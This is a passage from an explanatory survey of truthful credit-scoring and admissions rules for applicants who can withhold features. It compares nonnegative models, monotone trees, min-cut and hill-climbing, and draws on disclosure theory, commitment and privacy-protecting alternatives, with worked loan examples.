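Min-cut now rejects nearly everyone, because hardly any new applicant matches an earlier one. The binned nonnegative model beats both versions of hill-climbing on every dataset, by 4.9 points on the Polish data. It can combine weak evidence from dozens of features, whereas each of the 60 sub-rules uses at most two.

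The results don't show how much substitute features matter, because credit features mostly add to one another and the experiments deleted values at random. A college choosing between two tests might benefit more from sub-rules.

### Monotone trees and networks

Boosted trees and neural networks can learn substitutes and combinations without a list of sub-rules. They are truthful if every missing feature is encoded with the lowest possible input values and the prediction never falls when an input rises. Withholding a feature can then only lower inputs, so it can't raise the prediction.

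The lender has to code missing values itself, because software such as XGBoost normally sends them down whichever branch fits the training data better, which can reward withholding. A feature that may count against applicants also needs an inverted copy, with both inputs set to 0 when the value is missing. These copies also allow a monotone tree to favour middle values. If $x$ has an upper bound of 10, its copy is $10 - x$, and requiring $x$ to be at least 3 and the copy to be at least 4 selects values from 3 to 6.

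*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* measures how much monotonicity reduces a detector's AUC when attackers alter programs. On 40 hand-picked features, monotonicity lowered the AUC from 92.3% to 76.2% for boosted trees and from 89.9% to 69.0% for a neural network. On a standard set of several thousand features, the drops were smaller, from 97.5% to 92.7% for the trees and from 91.6% to 87.4% for the network. Like the other malware results, these losses don't carry over directly to lending.

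The experiment also shows that a monotone model's safety depends on which features it uses. No attack succeeded against the monotone models that used the hand-picked features, which attackers could only increase. With the standard features, many of which attackers could also reduce, the monotone trees withstood attacks on only 73.5% of samples, slightly fewer than ordinary trees did.

*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* therefore proposes learning the inputs as well. It proves that any robust classifier can be rewritten as a monotone one, but the proof works by ordering programs by the score the robust classifier already gives them. It therefore guarantees that a suitable mapping of the features exists but doesn't help to find one.

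The paper's system, ERDALT, learns a linear mapping from examples of attacks. If an attacker replaces one system call with an equivalent one, the first call's count falls by 1 and the second's rises by 1. Neither count is safe to use alone, but their sum doesn't change, so the mapping can use the sum. Training requires every known attack to leave the mapped features the same or higher. The detector is provably robust if there are finitely many possible changes to the features and the training examples include all of them. With 1,033 examples, it had an AUC of 93.0% and withstood attacks on 96.0% of samples, compared with 91.6% and 82.0% for an ordinary network.

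Learning the mapping is of little use to a lender whose applicants can only withhold features, because the lender already knows that withholding sets a feature's inputs to zero. With nonnegative inputs from copies or bins, a linear mapping is safe for every applicant only if all its weights are nonnegative, and the result is another monotone network. Learning the mapping could help if applicants could also swap one item for another.

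### Training against deleted features

Some methods protect accuracy against missing data without making withholding pointless. Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, trained a linear classifier on the assumption that an adversary will set up to $K$ features of each case to zero. With labels coded as $y=\pm1$ and score $s$, the loss for one case is

$$\max\Big(0,\;1-ys+\text{the sum of the } K \text{ largest values of } y\beta_jx_j\Big)$$

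The last term is the most the adversary can take away from a correct prediction. Minimising this loss plus a penalty on large weights is a quadratic program, which standard software can solve for about a thousand cases and a thousand features.

The method spreads the weight over many features, so that losing a few does less damage. In tests on handwritten digits with randomly deleted pixels, its error rate rose more slowly than that of a support vector machine, a standard linear classifier. On a public collection of spam, it did better even with nothing deleted, perhaps because there were only 50 training emails. Dekel and Shamir's *Learning to Classify with Missing and Corrupted Features* develops related methods based on linear programming and online learning.

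Methods that guard against deleted features suit broken sensors better than strategic applicants. The adversary in Globerson and Roweis deletes features to make every prediction worse, including predictions for good applicants, who would never delete their own best features. Weights can still be negative, so some applicants could still pass by hiding a feature. The method also allows for at most $K$ deleted features, but an applicant can leave out all of them.

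Strategic hiding has an older literature in information systems. *Discriminant Analysis with Strategically Manipulated Data* (Zhang, Aytug and Koehler, 2014) develops methods for linear classifiers whose subjects hide attributes, and combines them with methods against false values. That combination could suit a lender that can't verify reports. The known advantage of methods for strategic hiding over ordinary missing-data methods depends on having plenty of data, because it rests on an analysis of what happens as training sets grow large, given in *Comparison of imputation methods for discriminant analysis with strategically hidden data* (Zhang and Aytug, 2016).

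### More than two outcomes

A lender may want to offer several interest rates instead of a yes or no. *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* (Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer, 2021) extends the min-cut method to any number of outcomes. "Partial verification" means that each person can imitate some other types but not all, as when an applicant can hide a debt but can't invent savings. If everyone ranks the outcomes in the same order, the algorithm efficiently finds the truthful rule with the lowest loss.

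They also show that this stops working if the permitted misreports aren't transitive. Finding the best rule is then NP-hard even with two outcomes, so an efficient algorithm is unlikely to exist. If people rank the outcomes differently, finding the best rule without lotteries is NP-hard with just three outcomes. Lotteries over outcomes can reduce the decision-maker's costs by an arbitrarily large factor in some cases, but they don't help if costs are convex in the applicants' utility. With only "approve" and "reject", expected errors change linearly with the chance of approval, so a lender gains nothing from a lottery. The researchers also cover some costs that depend on everyone's outcomes together, such as a limited budget.

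Like the two-outcome version, this method needs a known and manageable list of types. Nonnegative logistic regression handles several outcomes more simply. Withholding a feature can't raise the score, so the lender can set any number of thresholds, provided higher scores always get better terms.

### Abstaining and secrecy

A decision-maker could also decline to decide some cases. *When In Doubt, Abstain* (Alkarmi, Huang and Liu, 2025) models people who can alter their features at a cost and a classifier that can abstain for a fixed penalty. The best abstention policy is never worse than having none, because never abstaining is one of the options. In the paper's example, a feature is spread evenly between −2 and 2, people above 0 are qualified, and anyone can move by up to 1. Without abstention, everyone between −1 and 0 moves to 0 and passes, which gives a 25% error rate. If the classifier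 abstains between −1 and 1, the threshold for passing rises to 1, which no unqualified person can reach. The classifier then abstains on a quarter of people, so if an abstention counts a fifth as much as an error, the loss falls from 0.25 to 0.05. *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (Huang, Alkarmi and Liu, 2026) extends the idea to a series of tests designed to reward real improvement over cheating in the long run.

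Abstention deters people here by making manipulation harder, but withholding a feature takes no effort. If the invented lender sent its 200 applicants without a payment record to a human reviewer, all 400 late payers would leave the field blank too, and the lender would have to pay for 600 reviews. This could still be worthwhile if the reviewer can find out who would repay. Rejecting all 600 applicants produces 240 errors, so perfect reviews would save money if each cost less than 0.4 times as much as an error.

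Shao and colleagues, who also study altered features, show that keeping the classifier secret can multiply the worst-case number of mistakes by $1/(1-\gamma)$ or $k_{\text{in}}$, depending on the circumstances. The discount factor $\gamma$ measures how slowly people forget earlier classifiers, and $k_{\text{in}}$ is the largest number of different profiles that can produce the same report. With $\gamma=0.9$, the first factor is 10. The second could be very large under withholding, since anyone can submit a blank form. Truthful classifiers avoid this problem because, if all the earlier classifiers were truthful, any weighted average of them is too, and reporting everything remains a best response.

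Partial secrecy can work when changing a feature takes effort. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* gives the example of a firm that announces a coding interview on either problem-solving or algorithms without saying which. Applicants who know only one topic may decide that preparing for both is too much work. But a late payer who expects to be rejected can leave a field blank without any effort, and doing so might help.

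### Which method to use

For most lenders, the binned nonnegative model is the best starting point, with a maximum or a product added for any substitutes or combinations they already know about. Hill-climbing or monotone trees are worth fitting for comparison, and adopting if they do clearly better on held-out data. If the models perform similarly, the choice may depend on how easily the lender can explain decisions. With a nonnegative model, the lender can give every applicant the same table of points, while with hill-climbing it has to explain to a rejected applicant why she failed each sub-rule.

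| Method | Number of features | Substitutes and combinations | Explaining a refusal | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonnegative with bins or copies | Few or many | Only with added inputs, such as a maximum or product | Easy, from a table of points | Least |
| Hill-climbing | About four, or many in small sets | Yes, within the chosen sub-rules | Manageable with a few sub-rules | More as sub-rules are added |
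| Min-cut | Very few, each with a few ranges | Yes, all of them | Hard, because it is a list of cases without general reasons | Many records of every combination |
| Monotone trees or networks | Many | Yes, learned from the data | Hard | Most, apart from min-cut |

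## What the rule does to people who lack the data

The best truthful rule in the 1,000-applicant example is right 72% of the time, but it rejects all 200 applicants without a payment record, 120 of whom would repay. It also rejects 120 applicants with late payments who would repay, but they at least have something on file that counts against them. The 120 without a record are rejected because the lender can't tell them apart from people who are hiding one.

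### Who is refused

A rule like this can treat equally reliable groups very differently, even if the lender never sees who belongs to which group. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 people, 600 of whom would repay. In one group 10% have no payment record, and in the other 40% have none. As before, 60% of people without a record would repay, and those with a record divide evenly between clean records and late payments.

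| | Group with few missing records | Group with many missing records |
|---|---|---|
| No payment record | 100 | 400 |
| Approved | 450 | 300 |
| Good applicants refused for late payments | 135 | 90 |
| Good applicants refused for lack of a record | 60 | 240 |

Good applicants who are refused because they have no record make up 6% of the first group and 24% of the second. Someone who would repay has a 67.5% chance of approval in the first group and a 45% chance in the second.

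Krishnaswamy and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their ethics statement, where they compare it to that of immigrants who can't get a credit card because they have no credit history. They call it inevitable to some extent, because if anyone could get in without reporting any features, everyone could get in by withholding all of theirs.

That argument is correct, but it only rules out approving a blank form while rejecting someone else. An applicant who lacks one feature can still be approved. Suppose the intercept is −1.0, a clean payment record adds 2.0, a steady job adds 0.9 and savings add 0.4. An applicant with a job and savings scores 0.3 and gets the loan without any payment record. A lender can therefore reduce the harm by adding features that people without a credit history often do have, such as a record of paying rent. A college that uses the higher of two test scores does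 the same for applicants who have taken only one.

The lender could also check who really has no record, for instance with a credit bureau, and approve those 200 applicants. If the lender checks every claim, only those 200 will make one, and every check will confirm what the applicant said. But if the lender stops checking, the late payers will also start to claim that they have no record, so the lender has to keep checking even if the checks cost money and seem pointless. *Costly Verification in Collective Decisions* (2019) describes this problem in a model of group decisions, where the decision-maker commits to costly checks although nobody lies in equilibrium.

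### What silence means in disclosure theory

In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each analysed what a buyer should conclude from the silence of a salesperson who can hide facts about a product but can't falsify them. If the buyer knows that the salesperson has the facts, the salesperson ends up disclosing everything. Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024), in *From Design to Disclosure*, explain that in these models any group that stays silent includes someone who would do better by speaking up. Suppose a product is worth 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability. If every seller stayed silent, buyers would pay 2, so sellers of the best product would reveal its value. Buyers would then pay only 1.5 when a seller stayed silent, so sellers of the middle product would reveal its value too. That would leave only sellers of the worst product silent, and buyers would infer from silence that a product is worth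 1.

This reasoning fails if some people have nothing to disclose, as Ronald Dye showed in 1985. Hart, Kremer and Perry (2015), in *Evidence Games*, give a simple version in which a dean wants to pay a professor what he is worth. Half of all professors have no evidence of their worth, which averages 60. A quarter have good evidence and are worth 90, and a quarter have bad evidence and are worth 30. Professors with good evidence show it and get 90. Those with bad evidence hide it among the professors who have none, and the dean pays everyone in this silent group its average worth:

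$$\frac{0.5\times 60+0.25\times 30}{0.75}=50$$

Professors who have no evidence get 10 less than they are worth, while those who hide bad evidence get 20 more.

The loan example works the same way if the lender sees each application before setting an interest rate based on the chance of repayment. Applicants with clean records report them and get the rate for a 90% chance. Late payers would get the rate for a 30% chance if they reported, so they stay silent. The silent group then has 600 people, 240 of whom would repay, and gets the rate for a 40% chance. Nonnegative logistic regression with an inverted copy produces the same estimates of 90% and 40%. People without a record would therefore do no better with a lender that published no rule and correctly estimated the silent group's chance of repayment.

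### When it helps to commit to a rule

A lender commits to a rule if it announces the rule in advance and sticks to it. Hart and colleagues show that commitment doesn't change the outcome in their setting, where everyone wants the highest possible reward and can reveal any part of the truth. Professors with bad evidence are worth less than professors with none, but they would show it only if the dean paid them at least as much. The best he can do is pay both groups 50, and he would choose that without making any promise.

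With only "approve" and "reject", the lender can reach 72% accuracy without commitment, but it isn't certain to. Late payers expect a rejection either way, so they lose nothing by reporting. If more than 300 of the 400 reported, over half of the silent applicants would be good risks and the lender would want to approve them. The 72% outcome therefore lasts only if at least 100 late payers stay silent. The lender could also end up in the worse outcome mentioned earlier, in which so many people with clean records leave the field blank that it approves everyone.

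A published truthful rule avoids both difficulties, provided that the lender keeps to it. If all the late payers report, the lender will notice that 60% of the people it rejects for a blank would have repaid, and it may be tempted to abandon the rule. The constraint on the weights helps, because a model retrained under it still can't score a blank above a late payment.

Hancart (2025), in *The (No) Value of Commitment*, gives a more general test. In a game with finitely many strategies for the agent, commitment adds nothing if the decision-maker's best achievable result doesn't jump when the rule changes slightly. Suppose the lender approves blanks with a small probability $\alpha$. All the late payers then leave the field blank, and the expected number of correct decisions is

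$$360+240\alpha+360(1-\alpha)=720-120\alpha$$

This approaches 720 smoothly as $\alpha$ approaches zero, so the rule passes the test.

Commitment can help when applicants want different things. In another example from Hart and colleagues, half of the professors have no evidence and are worth 60. The other half have bad evidence, are worth 30, and want a salary as close as possible to 50, because a higher one brings duties they dislike. Without commitment, the dean pays everyone 45, which is 15 away from what each professor is worth. If he can commit, he does best to pay 30 for bad evidence and 70 for silence. Both salaries are 20 away from 50, so professors with bad evidence are willing to show it. The dean then pays them what they are worth and overpays the others by 10. But if he paid slightly less for silence, all the professors with bad evidence would hide it, which is the kind of jump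 that Hancart's test checks for.

Hancart also shows that commitment can be valuable when everyone ranks the outcomes in the same order but some people care more than others about particular differences between them. In an example with three outcomes, the decision-maker offers the middle one to people who reveal bad evidence and a gamble between the other two to those who stay silent. This might apply to a lender that offers small, medium and large loans, but it doesn't apply to one that only approves or rejects, because its applicants have only one difference to care about.

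*Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) lets the cost of disclosing vary from person to person. Dye's model is the special case in which the cost is either zero or infinite. An immigrant who could obtain a credit report from abroad, but only with effort and expense, falls somewhere in between. Nonnegative weights ensure that reporting never lowers her score, but not that the report is worth getting. If it would earn her 0.2 points and she needs 1.0, she may sensibly leave the field blank. Bertomeu and colleagues found that company managers' earnings forecasts included many negative surprises, which the older models rule out but theirs allows. A blank field may therefore be weaker evidence about a person than the older models suggest.

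Ali and colleagues study cases where people gain nothing by revealing everything. For example, an insurer without competitors would use the information to offer a customer terms she would only just accept. Many outcomes are then possible, and being able to disclose a genetic test can leave customers better or worse off. This matters for a lender that tailors its prices to each applicant, but not for the yes-or-no decisions in the withholding model.

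### Protecting people who choose not to share

The disclosure models treat conclusions drawn from silence as useful information. Hart and colleagues even argue that judges and juries should be allowed to hold a defendant's silence against him. In *I Prefer Not To Say*, Leemann, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2022) argue instead that a decision not to share data is itself private information, and that a model shouldn't use it.

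Their main example is a health insurer that asks every customer for basic details, such as age and state of residence, and offers an optional fitness app. People who use such apps tend to be fitter, so an ordinary model would charge customers more for declining the app. The researchers call their alternative Protected User Consent. If $b$ stands for the basic data and $z$ for the optional data, the prediction is

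$$f=\begin{cases}E[Y\mid b] & \text{if the person doesn't share } z\\ E[Y\mid b,z,\text{shared}] & \text{if she does}\end{cases}$$

For someone who shares only basic data, the protected model's prediction is an average over everyone with the same basic data, including those who shared more. In one example, three customers have the same basic data. Two also share a fitness score and cost $3,000 and $5,000 to treat, while the third doesn't and costs $64,000. An ordinary model could predict $64,000 for the next customer who declines to share a score, but the protected model predicts $24,000, the average of all three.

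Leemann and colleagues prove that this model has the lowest possible loss among models that infer nothing from missing optional data. It also never does worse than a model that ignores the optional data. To train it, they add a copy of each complete record with the optional data deleted. In the loan example, 200 records already have the field blank, and this adds 800 more, 480 of them from people who would repay. Of the 1,000 blank records, 600 are from people who would repay, so the model gives anyone who leaves the field blank a 60% chance of repaying.

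Leemann and colleagues tested the method on several datasets, including one about the risk that criminal defendants will reoffend, where the optional feature was the number of prior offences. Among people with this number missing, 51.2% got a favourable prediction from a model that ignored prior offences for everyone, 32.9% from an ordinary model, and 51.3% from the protected model. The researchers had deleted the values themselves, with a probability that depended on the value, so the blanks were informative. The ordinary model's predictions were wrong for 41.5% of these people, and the protected model's for 44.5%. The researchers object to inferring anything from a missing value, even when doing so improves accuracy.

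### The price of protection when people withhold strategically

If late payers also leave the field blank, the protected model approves everyone, and its accuracy is 60% instead of 72%. The lender would make loans to 240 more people who repay, half of whom have no record, and to 360 more who don't. Accuracy treats refusing a good applicant and making a bad loan as equally bad, so the truthful rule is better by that measure. A decision-maker who thought refusing a good applicant was more than one and a half times as bad as accepting a bad one would prefer the protected model. Few lenders would think so, since a default usually costs more than the interest on a good loan, but a college or a public agency might.

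The comparison also depends on how many people withhold. If every late payer reported, the protected model would classify 760 applicants correctly. Each late payer who withholds lowers the expected number by 0.4, because the lender approves someone with only a 30% chance of repaying instead of rejecting them. The protected model is more accurate than the truthful rule as long as fewer than 100 of the 400 late payers withhold, assuming that late payers who would repay are as likely to withhold as those who would not.

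Leemann and colleagues also prove that their model still has the lowest loss when people share data only if it helps them, but they assume that the decision-maker must give everyone else the prediction based on basic data alone. In the loan example, this assumption fixes the estimate for a blank at 60%. The truthful rule does better only because it can lower that estimate to 40%. Some decision-makers don't have this freedom. According to Leemann and colleagues, many countries forbid insurers to raise the basic premium for people who don't share data, and US health insurers may vary premiums only by location, age, tobacco use, type of plan and cover for dependents.

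Under a related scheme, shared data can earn a bonus but never a penalty. The software drops any optional value that would make the result worse, so nobody has a reason to withhold data. Nonnegative logistic regression also never gives a shared value a lower score than a blank, but it fits the intercept to the data. The lender can get a model that gives only bonuses by instead fixing the intercept at the log odds for the basic data, here ln 1.5 = 0.405, and training only the nonnegative weights.

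| Rule | Estimate for a clean record | Late payments | Blank | Accuracy if all report | Accuracy with best responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonnegative with an inverted copy | 90% | 40% | 40% | 72% | 72% |
| Protected User Consent | 90% | 30% | 60% | 76% | 60% |
| Bonus only | 90% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Leemann and colleagues object to rules under which sharing less can only hurt, because such rules have to treat people who share nothing as if they had the worst possible value. They say this pressures people into sharing, and that a decision-maker who wants that should openly make the feature mandatory. But a mandatory feature would exclude everyone who lacks it, whereas a nonnegative model lets them make up the points on other features. The bonus-only scheme also shows that a lender can score a blank and the worst value equally in two ways. It can lower the estimate for blanks,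 which hurts people who lack data, or raise the estimate for the worst value, which costs the lender money.

Suppose half of an insurer's customers cost $2,000 a year and half cost $4,000, and the basic premium is the average, $3,000. The cheaper customers share their data and get a $1,000 bonus, so they pay $2,000, while the others share nothing and pay $3,000. The insurer collects an average of $2,500 per customer but spends $3,000. It has to offer a smaller bonus, raise the basic premium or accept a loss. If it raises the premium, customers who withhold their data only because they value their privacy pay for the bonus.

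Bonus-only rules suit cases where the optional data improves decisions mainly by identifying good applicants and the decision-maker can accept treating everyone else as average. The researchers' results suggest that using optional data this way can still reduce errors. When people shared prior offences only if it helped them, the protected model had an error rate of 40.9%, compared with 42.9% for a model that ignored prior offences and 36.7% for an ordinary one.

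### What applicants withhold in practice

Test-optional admissions offer some evidence on whether people withhold strategically. McManus and colleagues found that applicants mostly withheld low scores, and that test-takers withheld more often where long shutdowns had made the SAT hard to take.

Dye's model predicts this pattern. Suppose SAT scores are spread evenly between 1000 and 1600, students who haven't taken the test would have done equally well on average, and a college treats a missing score as the average for everyone who sends none. Students gain by sending any score above that average and withholding any score below it. Hiding a low score becomes safer as more applicants really have no score. If 20% of applicants haven't taken the test, the average for those who send no score is about 1185, and 31% of test-takers withhold theirs. If 50% haven't taken it, the average rises to about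 1249, and 41% withhold. If 80% haven't, the average is about 1283, and 47% withhold.

The admissions data shows that applicants considered how colleges would interpret a missing score, but not that they judged this correctly. Testing that would require comparing the admission rates of similar applicants with the same score who did and didn't send it. Applicants could easily make a mistake. In the example where half of the applicants have no score, submitted scores average about 1424. An applicant with 1350 who compared her score with that published average might withhold it, although the college would then treat her as if she had 1249. The 29% of test-takers who score between 1249 and 1424 could all make this mistake.

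Such mistakes hurt applicants more under a nonnegative model, which gives no points for a missing score, than under a rule that treats a missing score as average. Students with less access to advice may be more likely to make them. A college that uses a nonnegative model should therefore tell applicants on the form that a blank earns zero points and that no score they send can count against them.
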